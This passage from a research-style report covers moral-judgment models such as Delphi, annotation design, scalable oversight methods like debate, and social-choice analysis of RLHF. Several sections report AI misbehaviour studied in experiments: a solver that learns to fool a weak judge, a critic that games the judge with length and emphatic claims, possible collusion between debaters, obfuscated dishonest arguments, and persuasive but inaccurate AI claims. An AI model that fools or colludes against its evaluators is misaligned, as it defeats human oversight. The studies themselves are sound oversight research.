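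Delphi soon produced odd results. It labelled practising drums okay at 12:15 p.m. but rude at 12:30 p.m., and it approved of genocide "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that website visitors easily got racist and sexist verdicts from it, and that a disclaimer appeared within days.

Jiang and colleagues also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3% of them, and about 6% of those that mentioned people's social or economic status. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall failure rate fell to 0.2%, so in some of the failures Delphi may have been describing the world as it is. The researchers needed a standard other than the crowd's opinion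 to count the rest as errors. They note that the Declaration prohibits slavery whether or not some people support it.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, object to training models to make moral judgments at all and call such models "unsafe at any accuracy". They recall a well-known contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess came very close. The ox's weight could be checked, but morality, they argue, has no single verifiable answer, so treating it the same way is a category error. An average of moral opinions mostly reflects the status quo. They point out that hostility to Roma people is a majority view in some parts of Europe, and that a model trained on local opinion could adopt it. Past moral progress, such as the abolition of slavery, depended on people who argued against accepted views. When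 a model simply returns a verdict, people have nobody to argue with or hold responsible.

They also reject the claim that Delphi only describes what people believe. To call an act wrong is to say that people should not do it, so in their view a system that generates such verdicts is prescribing.

Jiang and colleagues reply to *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of this critique. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, whose organisers report moral opinions from many countries without endorsing them. They take no side on whether moral truths exist. If such truths exist, averaging many judgments might approach them, as averaging guesses approaches the number of marbles in a jar. If not, the average is raw material for a morality that people construct. *A Word on Machine Ethics* also argues that conflicting judgments can't be the basis for a consistent ethics. Jiang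 and colleagues reply that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, as in reflective equilibrium.

That last reply is convincing philosophically, but Delphi did not do the reconciling, as Jiang and colleagues concede, and it did not apply Rawls's test of who is a competent judge. The comparison with a survey is weaker, because a survey reports what share of which population holds a view, and Delphi output "It's wrong" without giving a population or a percentage. A system that output "about 80% of these American crowdworkers would call this wrong" would fit the comparison much better.

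The critique also has a gap, because Talat and colleagues don't refute moral realists, who think moral questions have right answers just as the ox had a true weight. Their example of anti-Roma prejudice even requires some standard by which a majority can be wrong. The contrast with the ox is more persuasive as a point about checking answers. Even if moral truths exist, nobody can measure how far the crowd's average is from them, as one could by weighing the ox.

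Jiang and colleagues agree that crowd opinion needs correcting, and tried two ways to correct it. In one, they trained Delphi further on crowdworkers' answers to 78,131 questions from website visitors, many about race, gender and other identities. This cut failures on the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. In the other, they combined Delphi's verdicts with ten general moral rules, such as not killing. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on a set of difficult, morally charged cases but lowered it by 2% on ordinary ones. Both corrections depended on researchers' decisions about which topics and rules mattered.

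### Asking for an opinion or for a rule

A developer can avoid some of this confusion by deciding what to ask annotators, the people who label the data. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two approaches. Descriptive annotation asks people for their own view, as a survey does. Prescriptive annotation asks them to apply a written rule, whether or not they agree with it. For the kidney, a descriptive question would be "Who do you think should get it?" and a prescriptive question would be "Who should get it under this hospital's policy?"

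To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues had 60 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They randomly assigned 20 annotators to each of three sets of instructions and measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
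| Apply the definition with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition did not increase agreement, and the annotators who used it disagreed about much the same posts as the annotators who gave their personal view. They were apparently filling the gaps in the definition with their own opinions. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers did the same with the word "boundaries", and evaluators who have to pick the more "helpful" answer may well do so too.

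Under detailed guidelines, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, and developers can correct either. A machine can then be more reliable than its trainers, in that it applies the rule correctly more often. A kappa of 0.78 shows that people can follow the guidelines, but the guidelines may still define hate speech poorly. Anyone can read and challenge them, which is harder to do with opinions that are only implicit in thousands of labels.

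Descriptive labels suit a developer who wants to know what people think, but they need far more annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing opinion on each item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of people. Because there is no specified right answer, it is also hard to tell a sincere minority view from a careless click. They warn most strongly against not choosing an approach, since the resulting labels neither represent a population's opinions nor follow one rule consistently.

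Rules also leave room for interpretation. Even with a long legal definition of hate speech, annotators rely partly on their own judgment. Before a machine could learn the right answer about the parent, the hospital would have to write down whether dependent children count, how much they count against a longer wait, and whether an elderly relative in the patient's care counts too.

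## Can AI assistance help evaluators judge better and agree more?

Even if a hospital writes down its rule for allocating kidneys, people still need to check whether a system's recommendations follow that rule. If each recommendation is based on 80 pages of medical records, an evaluator with ten minutes will miss things. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to help people supervise work they could not judge well unaided, usually by giving them AI assistants. The aim is to produce better labels, whereas weak-to-strong training accepts flawed labels and aims to learn more from them.

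### Four ways to help an evaluator

In the simplest method, a model writes a critique listing the flaws it finds in a piece of work, and the evaluator uses the critique to judge the work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so critics may not keep up with the work they have to check.

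Amplification splits a hard question into parts that people can judge.

1. A person breaks the question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers.
2. Developers train a new model to give, in a single step, the answer that the person reached with the assistants' help.
3. The new model replaces the assistants, and the person moves on to harder questions.

If every question splits into ten, three rounds of splitting turn one question into 1,000 small ones. Even if each small answer is right 99.9% of the time, the final answer is right only 37% of the time, assuming errors are independent and a single mistake spoils the result. Some questions are also hard to split. An editor can check each chapter of a novel for contradictions, but must consider the whole book to judge whether the ending works.

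Recursive reward modelling trains assistants to help with evaluation. Suppose evaluators have to compare two designs for a bridge. Developers first train one assistant to estimate costs and another to check loads, using human feedback on these narrower tasks. Evaluators then use the assistants' reports to compare the whole designs, and developers train a reward model on their choices. A system trained with that reward model can then help people evaluate something harder. Any mistake that evaluators miss at one level can pass to the assistants at the next.

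The fourth method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two models take turns making short statements on opposite sides of a question, and a judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's mistakes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes the similarity to amplification, since a debate also narrows a difficult question to a claim that someone can easily check.

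### A debate about a story the judge has not read

Suppose a judge has to decide why Mara, the captain in a 60-page science-fiction story, turns her ship around. Answer A, the correct one, is that she wants to rescue her brother. Answer B is that the ship is short of fuel. Only the debaters have the story, but a program confirms for the judge that every quotation comes from it.

1. Debater B quotes a sentence in which the fuel gauge drops just before Mara turns the ship. Debater A quotes her promise to come back for her brother. The judge can't yet tell which passage matters more.
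2. Debater A quotes a later scene in which Mara admits that she tampered with the gauge so that the crew would not question her.
3. Debater B replies that she may be lying in that scene. Debater A quotes the mechanic, who finds the tank half full, and B has no passage that explains this.

The judge can now choose A after reading a few sentences. If B had argued alone, the judge would have seen only the falling gauge.

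Debate works here because a few short passages are enough to answer the question. If the answer depended on homesickness that builds up over 60 pages, each side could quote a dozen sentences in its favour, and the judge might have no good way to weigh them.

### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues compare debate with classes of problems in computer science. A judge working alone can check any answer that comes with a complete proof of manageable length, and the problems with such answers form a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class.

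Proving that the first player can force a win in a 20-move game with ten options at each move could require examining an astronomical number of possible games. But if two perfect debaters play one game, the judge only has to see who won. The promise of debate therefore depends on the debaters playing perfectly and the judge getting the last, simple step right. In a first experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Having debaters choose which pixels to reveal raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

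Because real debaters have limited computing power, they face the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with, say, 100 difficult claims, one of which is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the false claim, and challenging one at random succeeds only one time in 100. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

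*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers one way around the problem, a form of debate in which the honest side can win with limited computation. But debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that people can judge. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover instead splits its argument into claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the example, the estimator can give all 100 claims a probability of 99%. At those probabilities, about one claim should be false, so the estimates don't support a conclusion that needs all 100. If the prover doesn't know which claim is false either, it cannot reliably pick one with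 the wrong probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation. But some correct arguments also lose. A valid proof with 100 essential steps fails if each step gets a probability of 99%. An honest prover needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. An example is many overlapping tests showing that a program works. An early version of the main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

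The theorem describes players who have found good strategies, but training may not find those strategies. In the experiments in *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026), trained players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

### Testing judges who do not know the answer

To test whether assistance works, researchers need questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. They can hide a text from the judge, as in the story about Mara, or choose a judge with less knowledge or ability than the debaters. They then compare debate with two baselines. In one, the judge answers alone. In the other, called consultancy, a single model argues for an answer the researchers assigned it, which is often wrong.

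Consultancy can be a weak baseline. If the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always sides with the consultant will be only 50% accurate. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on these experiments, Julian Michael describes a judge model that sided with the AI arguing to it about 90% of the time. He and his colleagues then trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), and debate was still the only method in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

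In an early test in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer hard questions about long texts. Debate worked much better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where Khan, Hughes and colleagues had judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without it. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

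In that set-up, debaters could supply evidence that the judge could not otherwise see. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind also tested model judges on subjects such as mathematics and programming, where the judge sees the same material as the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that without hidden information, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters.

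### Newer results with people and models as judges

Carro and colleagues ran their own experiments with 507 people on ten little-known developments in science and technology. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a single consultant, and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant, and each debater made three statements of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. The researchers also used several language models as judges.

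| Judge and method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant but easy to overstate. They started below 50% accuracy, so guessing at random the second time would also have raised their score. With roughly 100 people per condition, the nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could be due to chance. No subject experts checked the statements. The models already had many of the facts, which left them less to gain, but that doesn't explain why some models got worse.

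Combining the human judges' votes helped more. After a debate, majority votes were right 62.5% of the time, and votes weighted by confidence 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. More confident judges were also more accurate. Those who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges.

To explain when debate helps, Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a programming or logic problem, a critic agree or disagree, and a weaker model decide whether the solution was correct. Compared with letting the first model defend its solution unopposed, adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. The critic made no difference for the other two pairs.

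In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The experiments also suggest that a single critique may be enough, because it brought most of the benefit and further rounds of argument brought no measurable gain.

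AI assistance may also help least on complex tasks, where people need it most. In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation* (2025), people answered questions about banks' public disclosures. An interactive AI tool raised the paper's measure of accuracy from 66.7% to 90.0% on the simplest questions, but only from 34.5% to 40.7% on the most complex ones.

Debate was originally meant to train better models, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a weaker model as the judge in place of human evaluators. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic that earned more when the judge rejected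 the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. No people judged these debates. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to design the rules and audit the results, because judging long AI tasks one by one would take too much time.

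### Does assistance make evaluators agree?

An assistant can remove some disagreement by pointing out an overlooked error or an ambiguous question. But evaluators who use the same assistant may also agree because they copy its mistakes.

Suppose evaluators answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. An assistant then suggests the same answer to every evaluator, and each follows it half the time, at random.

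| Assistant | Each evaluator is right | Two evaluators agree | A majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| Right 80% of the time | 75% | 70.5% | 80% |
| Right 60% of the time | 65% | 66.5% | 60% |

Both assistants increase agreement, but one makes the evaluators less accurate. The better assistant raises each evaluator's accuracy but makes a large panel's majority vote less accurate. The evaluators now make mistakes on the same cases, so the majority is right only when the assistant is. A developer who plans to combine many labels should therefore collect some of them before showing evaluators any suggestion.

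Real evaluators don't follow advice at random, and few studies measure both their accuracy and their agreement. In *iSight* (2026), pathologists assessed stained tissue samples and could revise their answers after seeing an AI model's. Their agreement (average kappa) rose from 0.63 to 0.70. Their accuracy also improved, to 70%, 60% and 56% on three tasks, but the model alone scored 79%, 70% and 68%, so they would have been more accurate if they had always copied it. Because they all saw the same model's predictions, their agreement may have risen as much from sharing a source as from better judgment.

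*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) examines people who marked unusual events in videos. Those with AI suggestions agreed with each other slightly more, scoring 0.67 instead of 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study measures accuracy by how closely the annotators matched their own consensus, so it can't show whether assistance moved them towards the truth.

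Debate experiments mostly report accuracy rather than agreement, and one can rise while the other falls. If 90% of evaluators hold a false belief, two chosen at random agree 82% of the time. A debate that corrects half of the mistaken evaluators raises average accuracy from 10% to 55% but lowers agreement to about 50%.

Assistants can also settle a dispute before the evaluator sees it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two models look for the specific point that caused their disagreement and let either change its answer. Model judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debates. The method assumes that the models reason honestly, and the tests covered only questions where at least one model started with the right answer. If both models agree on a wrong answer, which the researchers call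 an agreement trap, the judge will probably accept it.

Pressure to agree can make judges less accurate. When Carro and colleagues required panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time and judges in the majority only 5%, regardless of which side was right.

### Disagreements that evidence does not settle

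In the kidney case, a debate could settle what would happen to the children, but not how much their loss should count. A critique could show that an evaluator's views on how much it should count are inconsistent. If two evaluators disagree but each is consistent, none of the four methods provides an obvious way to decide between them.

Peer review offers a rough comparison. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of research papers. Two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was.

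Much of that gap arises because significance had three possible answers and correctness only two. After correction for chance, agreement was similar, with a kappa of 0.28 for correctness and 0.31 for significance. For AI-written criticisms, however, kappa was 0.47 for correctness and 0.22 for significance. AI critiques may therefore help evaluators agree that a flaw exists while still disagreeing about how much it should count.

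### Agreement through persuasion

An assistant could also produce agreement on a question of value by persuading evaluators. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive AI systems are. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. Compared with a conversation about something else, elite competitive debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of people.

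If that 48% applies to a panel where 40% of evaluators support a proposal, and nobody already on the AI's side changes their mind, then AI arguing for the proposal raises support to 69%. AI arguing against it raises opposition from 60% to 79%. The chance that two evaluators agree rises from 52% to 57% in the first case and to 67% in the second, but whoever instructs the AI determines what the panel agrees on.

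Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, but that would not protect a training process, because it records an evaluator's verdict straight away.

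These systems were instructed to persuade. Ordinary RLHF could teach a model to persuade without being told to. But Chandna and colleagues object that in the best-known experiment, the model rarely saw enough of the story to answer correctly, so it could learn little except persuasion.

### Does an opponent solve the problem?

Defenders of debate can reply that nobody argued against the AI in these conversations. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent can point out false claims, and a word limit prevents either side from overwhelming the judge with information. Some evidence supports this reply. More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in the experiments with hidden stories, and Carro and colleagues' participants improved after debates but not after consultancy.

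An opponent can also mislead the judge. When Kenton and colleagues first trained their critic without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge preferred long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Even with a limit of up to 150 words, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained an irrefutable flaw. Stricter limits leave less room for such tricks, but also less room to explain a real mistake. Debate also requires both sides to try to win, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that two misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

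An opponent is most useful when the judge can check who is right. In the story about Mara, the program verified the quotations, and the half-full tank was hard to explain away. If an opponent calls a statistic false without showing why, the judge has a second claim to assess and no better way to assess it. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that people are poor at judging between such claims without help.

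When a debate is about values, everything both sides say may be true. A debate about the kidney could ensure that every evaluator hears the case for the parent and the case for equal treatment, which is fairer than letting one AI system argue for whatever its developer prefers. But if 55% of evaluators favour the parent afterwards, there is no answer key to show whether the debate brought them closer to being right. The hospital would have better-informed opinions but would still have to decide how to combine them.

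## Can conflicting preferences be combined into one target?

A hospital asks three evaluators to rank three draft rules for allocating kidneys. Rule A favours parents of young children, rule B favours whoever has waited longest, and rule C favours whoever would gain the most years of life.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | A | B | C |
| Evaluator 2 | B | C | A |
| Evaluator 3 | C | A | B |

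Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences run in a circle, although each evaluator's ranking is consistent. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, there is another that two of the three evaluators prefer. Social choice theory, the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences, calls this a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who also proved the jury theorem.

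A reward model cannot reproduce the cycle, because it would have to score the first rule above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. When trained on these comparisons, it gives all three rules the same score.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered methods that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, list what he required of such a method:

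- It works for any set of rankings that people might submit.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B (unanimity).
- The collective order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B, and not on where they place C (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always prevail, meets all four conditions. Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition, as the kidney example shows.

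A reward model accepts any set of comparisons, and its scores always form a ranking without cycles. If it also treats all evaluators alike, so that no evaluator is a dictator, it cannot satisfy both unanimity and independence. Ordinary RLHF violates independence, and some reward models violate unanimity too.

Conitzer and colleagues conclude that any acceptable way of combining rankings has to relax independence. There are many ways to do so, and they can give completely different results, as in their example of 23 people ranking three options.

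| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | A, B, C | A, C, B | B, C, A | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10) and C to A (15 to 8). Three well-known voting rules pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
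- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, the one for A over B. That leaves B ahead of C and C ahead of A, so B wins.

Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF in 2023, but the theorem fits AI training only loosely. If evaluators disagree only because some of them are mistaken, there is a correct answer, and developers can judge a method by how often it finds it. A chatbot also doesn't need a complete ranking of its possible answers, although Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem holds for methods that only pick a winner. And the theorem allows for every possible set of preferences, but not all of them will occur in practice. If an odd number of evaluators differ only in their ideal length for an answer, and each prefers answers closer to that ideal, their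 majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

The most important objection is that rankings leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. If ratings meant the same thing for everyone, a developer could avoid the theorem's result by choosing the option with the highest average rating. The objection is weaker against ordinary RLHF, because comparisons reveal the strength of a preference only indirectly.

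### Ordinary RLHF as a Borda count

Fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons has the effect of a vote. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with all pairs compared equally often, and a model that can give each answer any score.

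It starts from a property of the best fit, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. The share of comparisons that the model expects an answer to win must equal the share it actually wins. If $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of evaluators who prefer $a$ to $b$, then for every answer $a$

$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}} = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$

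where the sums cover all the answers and an answer ties with itself. The right side is the answer's Borda score. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

Suppose three people rank A first, B second and C third, while two people rank B first, C second and A third.

| | Points from the three | Points from the two | Total |
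|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose three people rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and two people rank them B, C, A. A beats B by three votes to two, but B wins the Borda count by 7 to 6. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these preferences scores B about 0.3 higher than A, so it predicts that people prefer A to B 42% of the time, when 60% do. If the developers remove C and refit the model, A leads by 0.4. Including C therefore reverses the order of A and B, even though everyone prefers B to C and so nobody would want the group to choose C.

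B is a defensible choice, since two of the five people put A last and nobody puts B last. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that many love and many hate. According to Halpern and colleagues, the classic criticism is that the method can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

Letting the result depend on which other answers were compared is harder to defend. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose 55% of evaluators prefer Y to X, 60% prefer X to Z, and 52% prefer Y to Z. Summing each answer's shares puts Y ahead of X by 1.07 to 1.05. If the data also include a paraphrase of Z, X gains another 0.60 and Y another 0.52, so X now leads by 1.65 to 1.59, although no evaluator has changed their mind about X or Y.

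Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others. Z and its paraphrase would then roughly share the weight of a single answer. Developers still have to decide which answers count as similar.

The same problem affects chatbot rankings. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that Chatbot Arena uses the same Bradley-Terry fit to rank chatbots from users' choices between two anonymous chatbots' answers. A chatbot's rank can therefore depend on which opponents it has faced.

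The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. If the three who favour A pretend to rank C second and B last, B's total falls to 4, and A wins with 6 points to C's 5. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that evaluators could influence a reward model this way. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines methods that remove the incentive to lie. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and adopts that person's favourite.

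### When a reward model overrules everyone

In practice, a reward model cannot set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters determine all the scores. It can therefore violate unanimity, ranking one answer above another that everyone prefers. For example, a crude model might only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. If everyone likes a 200-word answer best, a 50-word answer second and a 60-word answer least, the best fit rewards length, because that gets both comparisons with the 200-word answer right. But it also ranks the 60-word answer above the 50-word one.

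According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that such failures can occur for a wide class of loss functions, including the usual one, when a score is a weighted sum of fixed features. Later work extended the result to richer models. The theorem shows that these failures are possible, but not how often they happen.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured a more practical effect of pooling, using a public collection of comparisons in which some evaluators had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested reward models on pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time. One trained on the pooled comparisons did so 25.1% of the time, because its training data did not show which instruction lay behind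 each choice. However, the harmlessness model identified the more helpful answer only about half the time, no better than guessing, compared with 68% for the pooled model.

### Slight and strong preferences

Suppose evaluators privately value two answers on a scale from 0 to 10 as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of evaluators | 6 | 5 |
| 40% of evaluators | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 4.0 | 6.6 |

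If everyone picks the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward, although B has a much higher average value. If the 40% valued B at only 2, A would have the higher average, by 4.0 to 3.8, but everyone would make the same choices, so a developer who sees only those choices cannot tell the two populations apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high-school students about college. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The students who need the grant have far more at stake, but they are outnumbered, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

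Real evaluators, like the people in the kidney experiments, waver over close decisions, so their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are. If the 60% in the table who prefer A picked it only 55% of the time, and the 40% who prefer B picked it 98% of the time, B would win about two thirds of the comparisons. But someone who already picks B 98% of the time can't pick it much more often if their preference becomes twice as strong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the ranking by average value.

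Developers could ask for ratings instead, but people use scales differently and can exaggerate. Ghafouri and colleagues also cite experiments in which people chose one option over another but rated the second one higher, so the two methods can give conflicting results even for one person.

Another solution is to ask each person more than one question. Asking about the same pair twice would show whether a 50/50 split comes from indifference or from strong feelings on both sides, because indifferent people often change their answers. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole mix of preferences in a population, under some assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

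Stronger preferences may not always deserve more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Protecting the worst-off group

Gölz and colleagues cite an argument by Chakraborty and colleagues that RLHF may follow a majority and ignore a minority. An alternative called MaxMin-RLHF uses a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$ and trains the chatbot to maximize the average reward of whichever group does worst:

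$$\max_\pi \min_g \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r_g(y)]$$

Here $\pi$ gives the probability of each answer $y$, and the formula leaves out the usual penalty for departing from the original model.

With the values in the table, always giving A leaves the minority with 1, and always giving B leaves the majority with 5. A chatbot that gives B five times out of nine does better by this standard, because both groups then average 5.4. But compared with always giving B, this mixture lowers the overall average from 6.6 to 5.4, because the majority gains less than half a point and the minority loses more than three and a half.

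A very small group can cause an even larger loss for everyone else. If one answer is worth 9 points to 99% of people and 3 points to the rest, and another is worth 4 points to everyone, the formula favours the second, even though 99% of people lose five points.

The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Preference comparisons alone cannot support this, because adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged. Adding 5 to the minority's scores in the table makes them 6 and 14. The majority is then never better off than the minority, and the best policy under the formula is always to give A. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as equal satisfaction across groups, and which groups to recognise.

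### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, does not give answers a score at all. It treats training as a game between two chatbots in which evaluators prefer one chatbot's answer or the other's. The aim is a chatbot that no rival can beat more than half the time:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that evaluators prefer an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. In the three-way kidney cycle, the solution is to choose each rule a third of the time, like a good player of rock-paper-scissors. Any predictable choice would lose to one of the others. Where a majority prefers one answer to every alternative, the method always gives that answer.

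Developers cannot solve the game exactly for real chatbots, because a chatbot can write an unlimited number of answers. They approximate the solution by training a chatbot against versions of itself, usually with a penalty for departing from the original model.

A developer can also start with desirable properties, or axioms, and look for a method that satisfies them. For example, a developer who wants an answer to win whenever majorities prefer it to each alternative could use the Copeland rule, which scores each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already apply this rule in effect, because they replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model.

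| Method | Five-person example | 23-person example |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count, as in ordinary RLHF | B | C |
| Copeland rule | A | Three-way tie |
| Nash learning | A | A 27%, B 64%, C 9% |

In the five-person example, both the Copeland rule and Nash learning pick A whether or not C is present, but they have different drawbacks. The Copeland rule ignores margins, so a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. Nash learning can give two people different answers to the same question by chance, which would be hard to accept when allocating kidneys. It also gives A every time if 60% of people always choose A over B, however strongly the other 40% feel.

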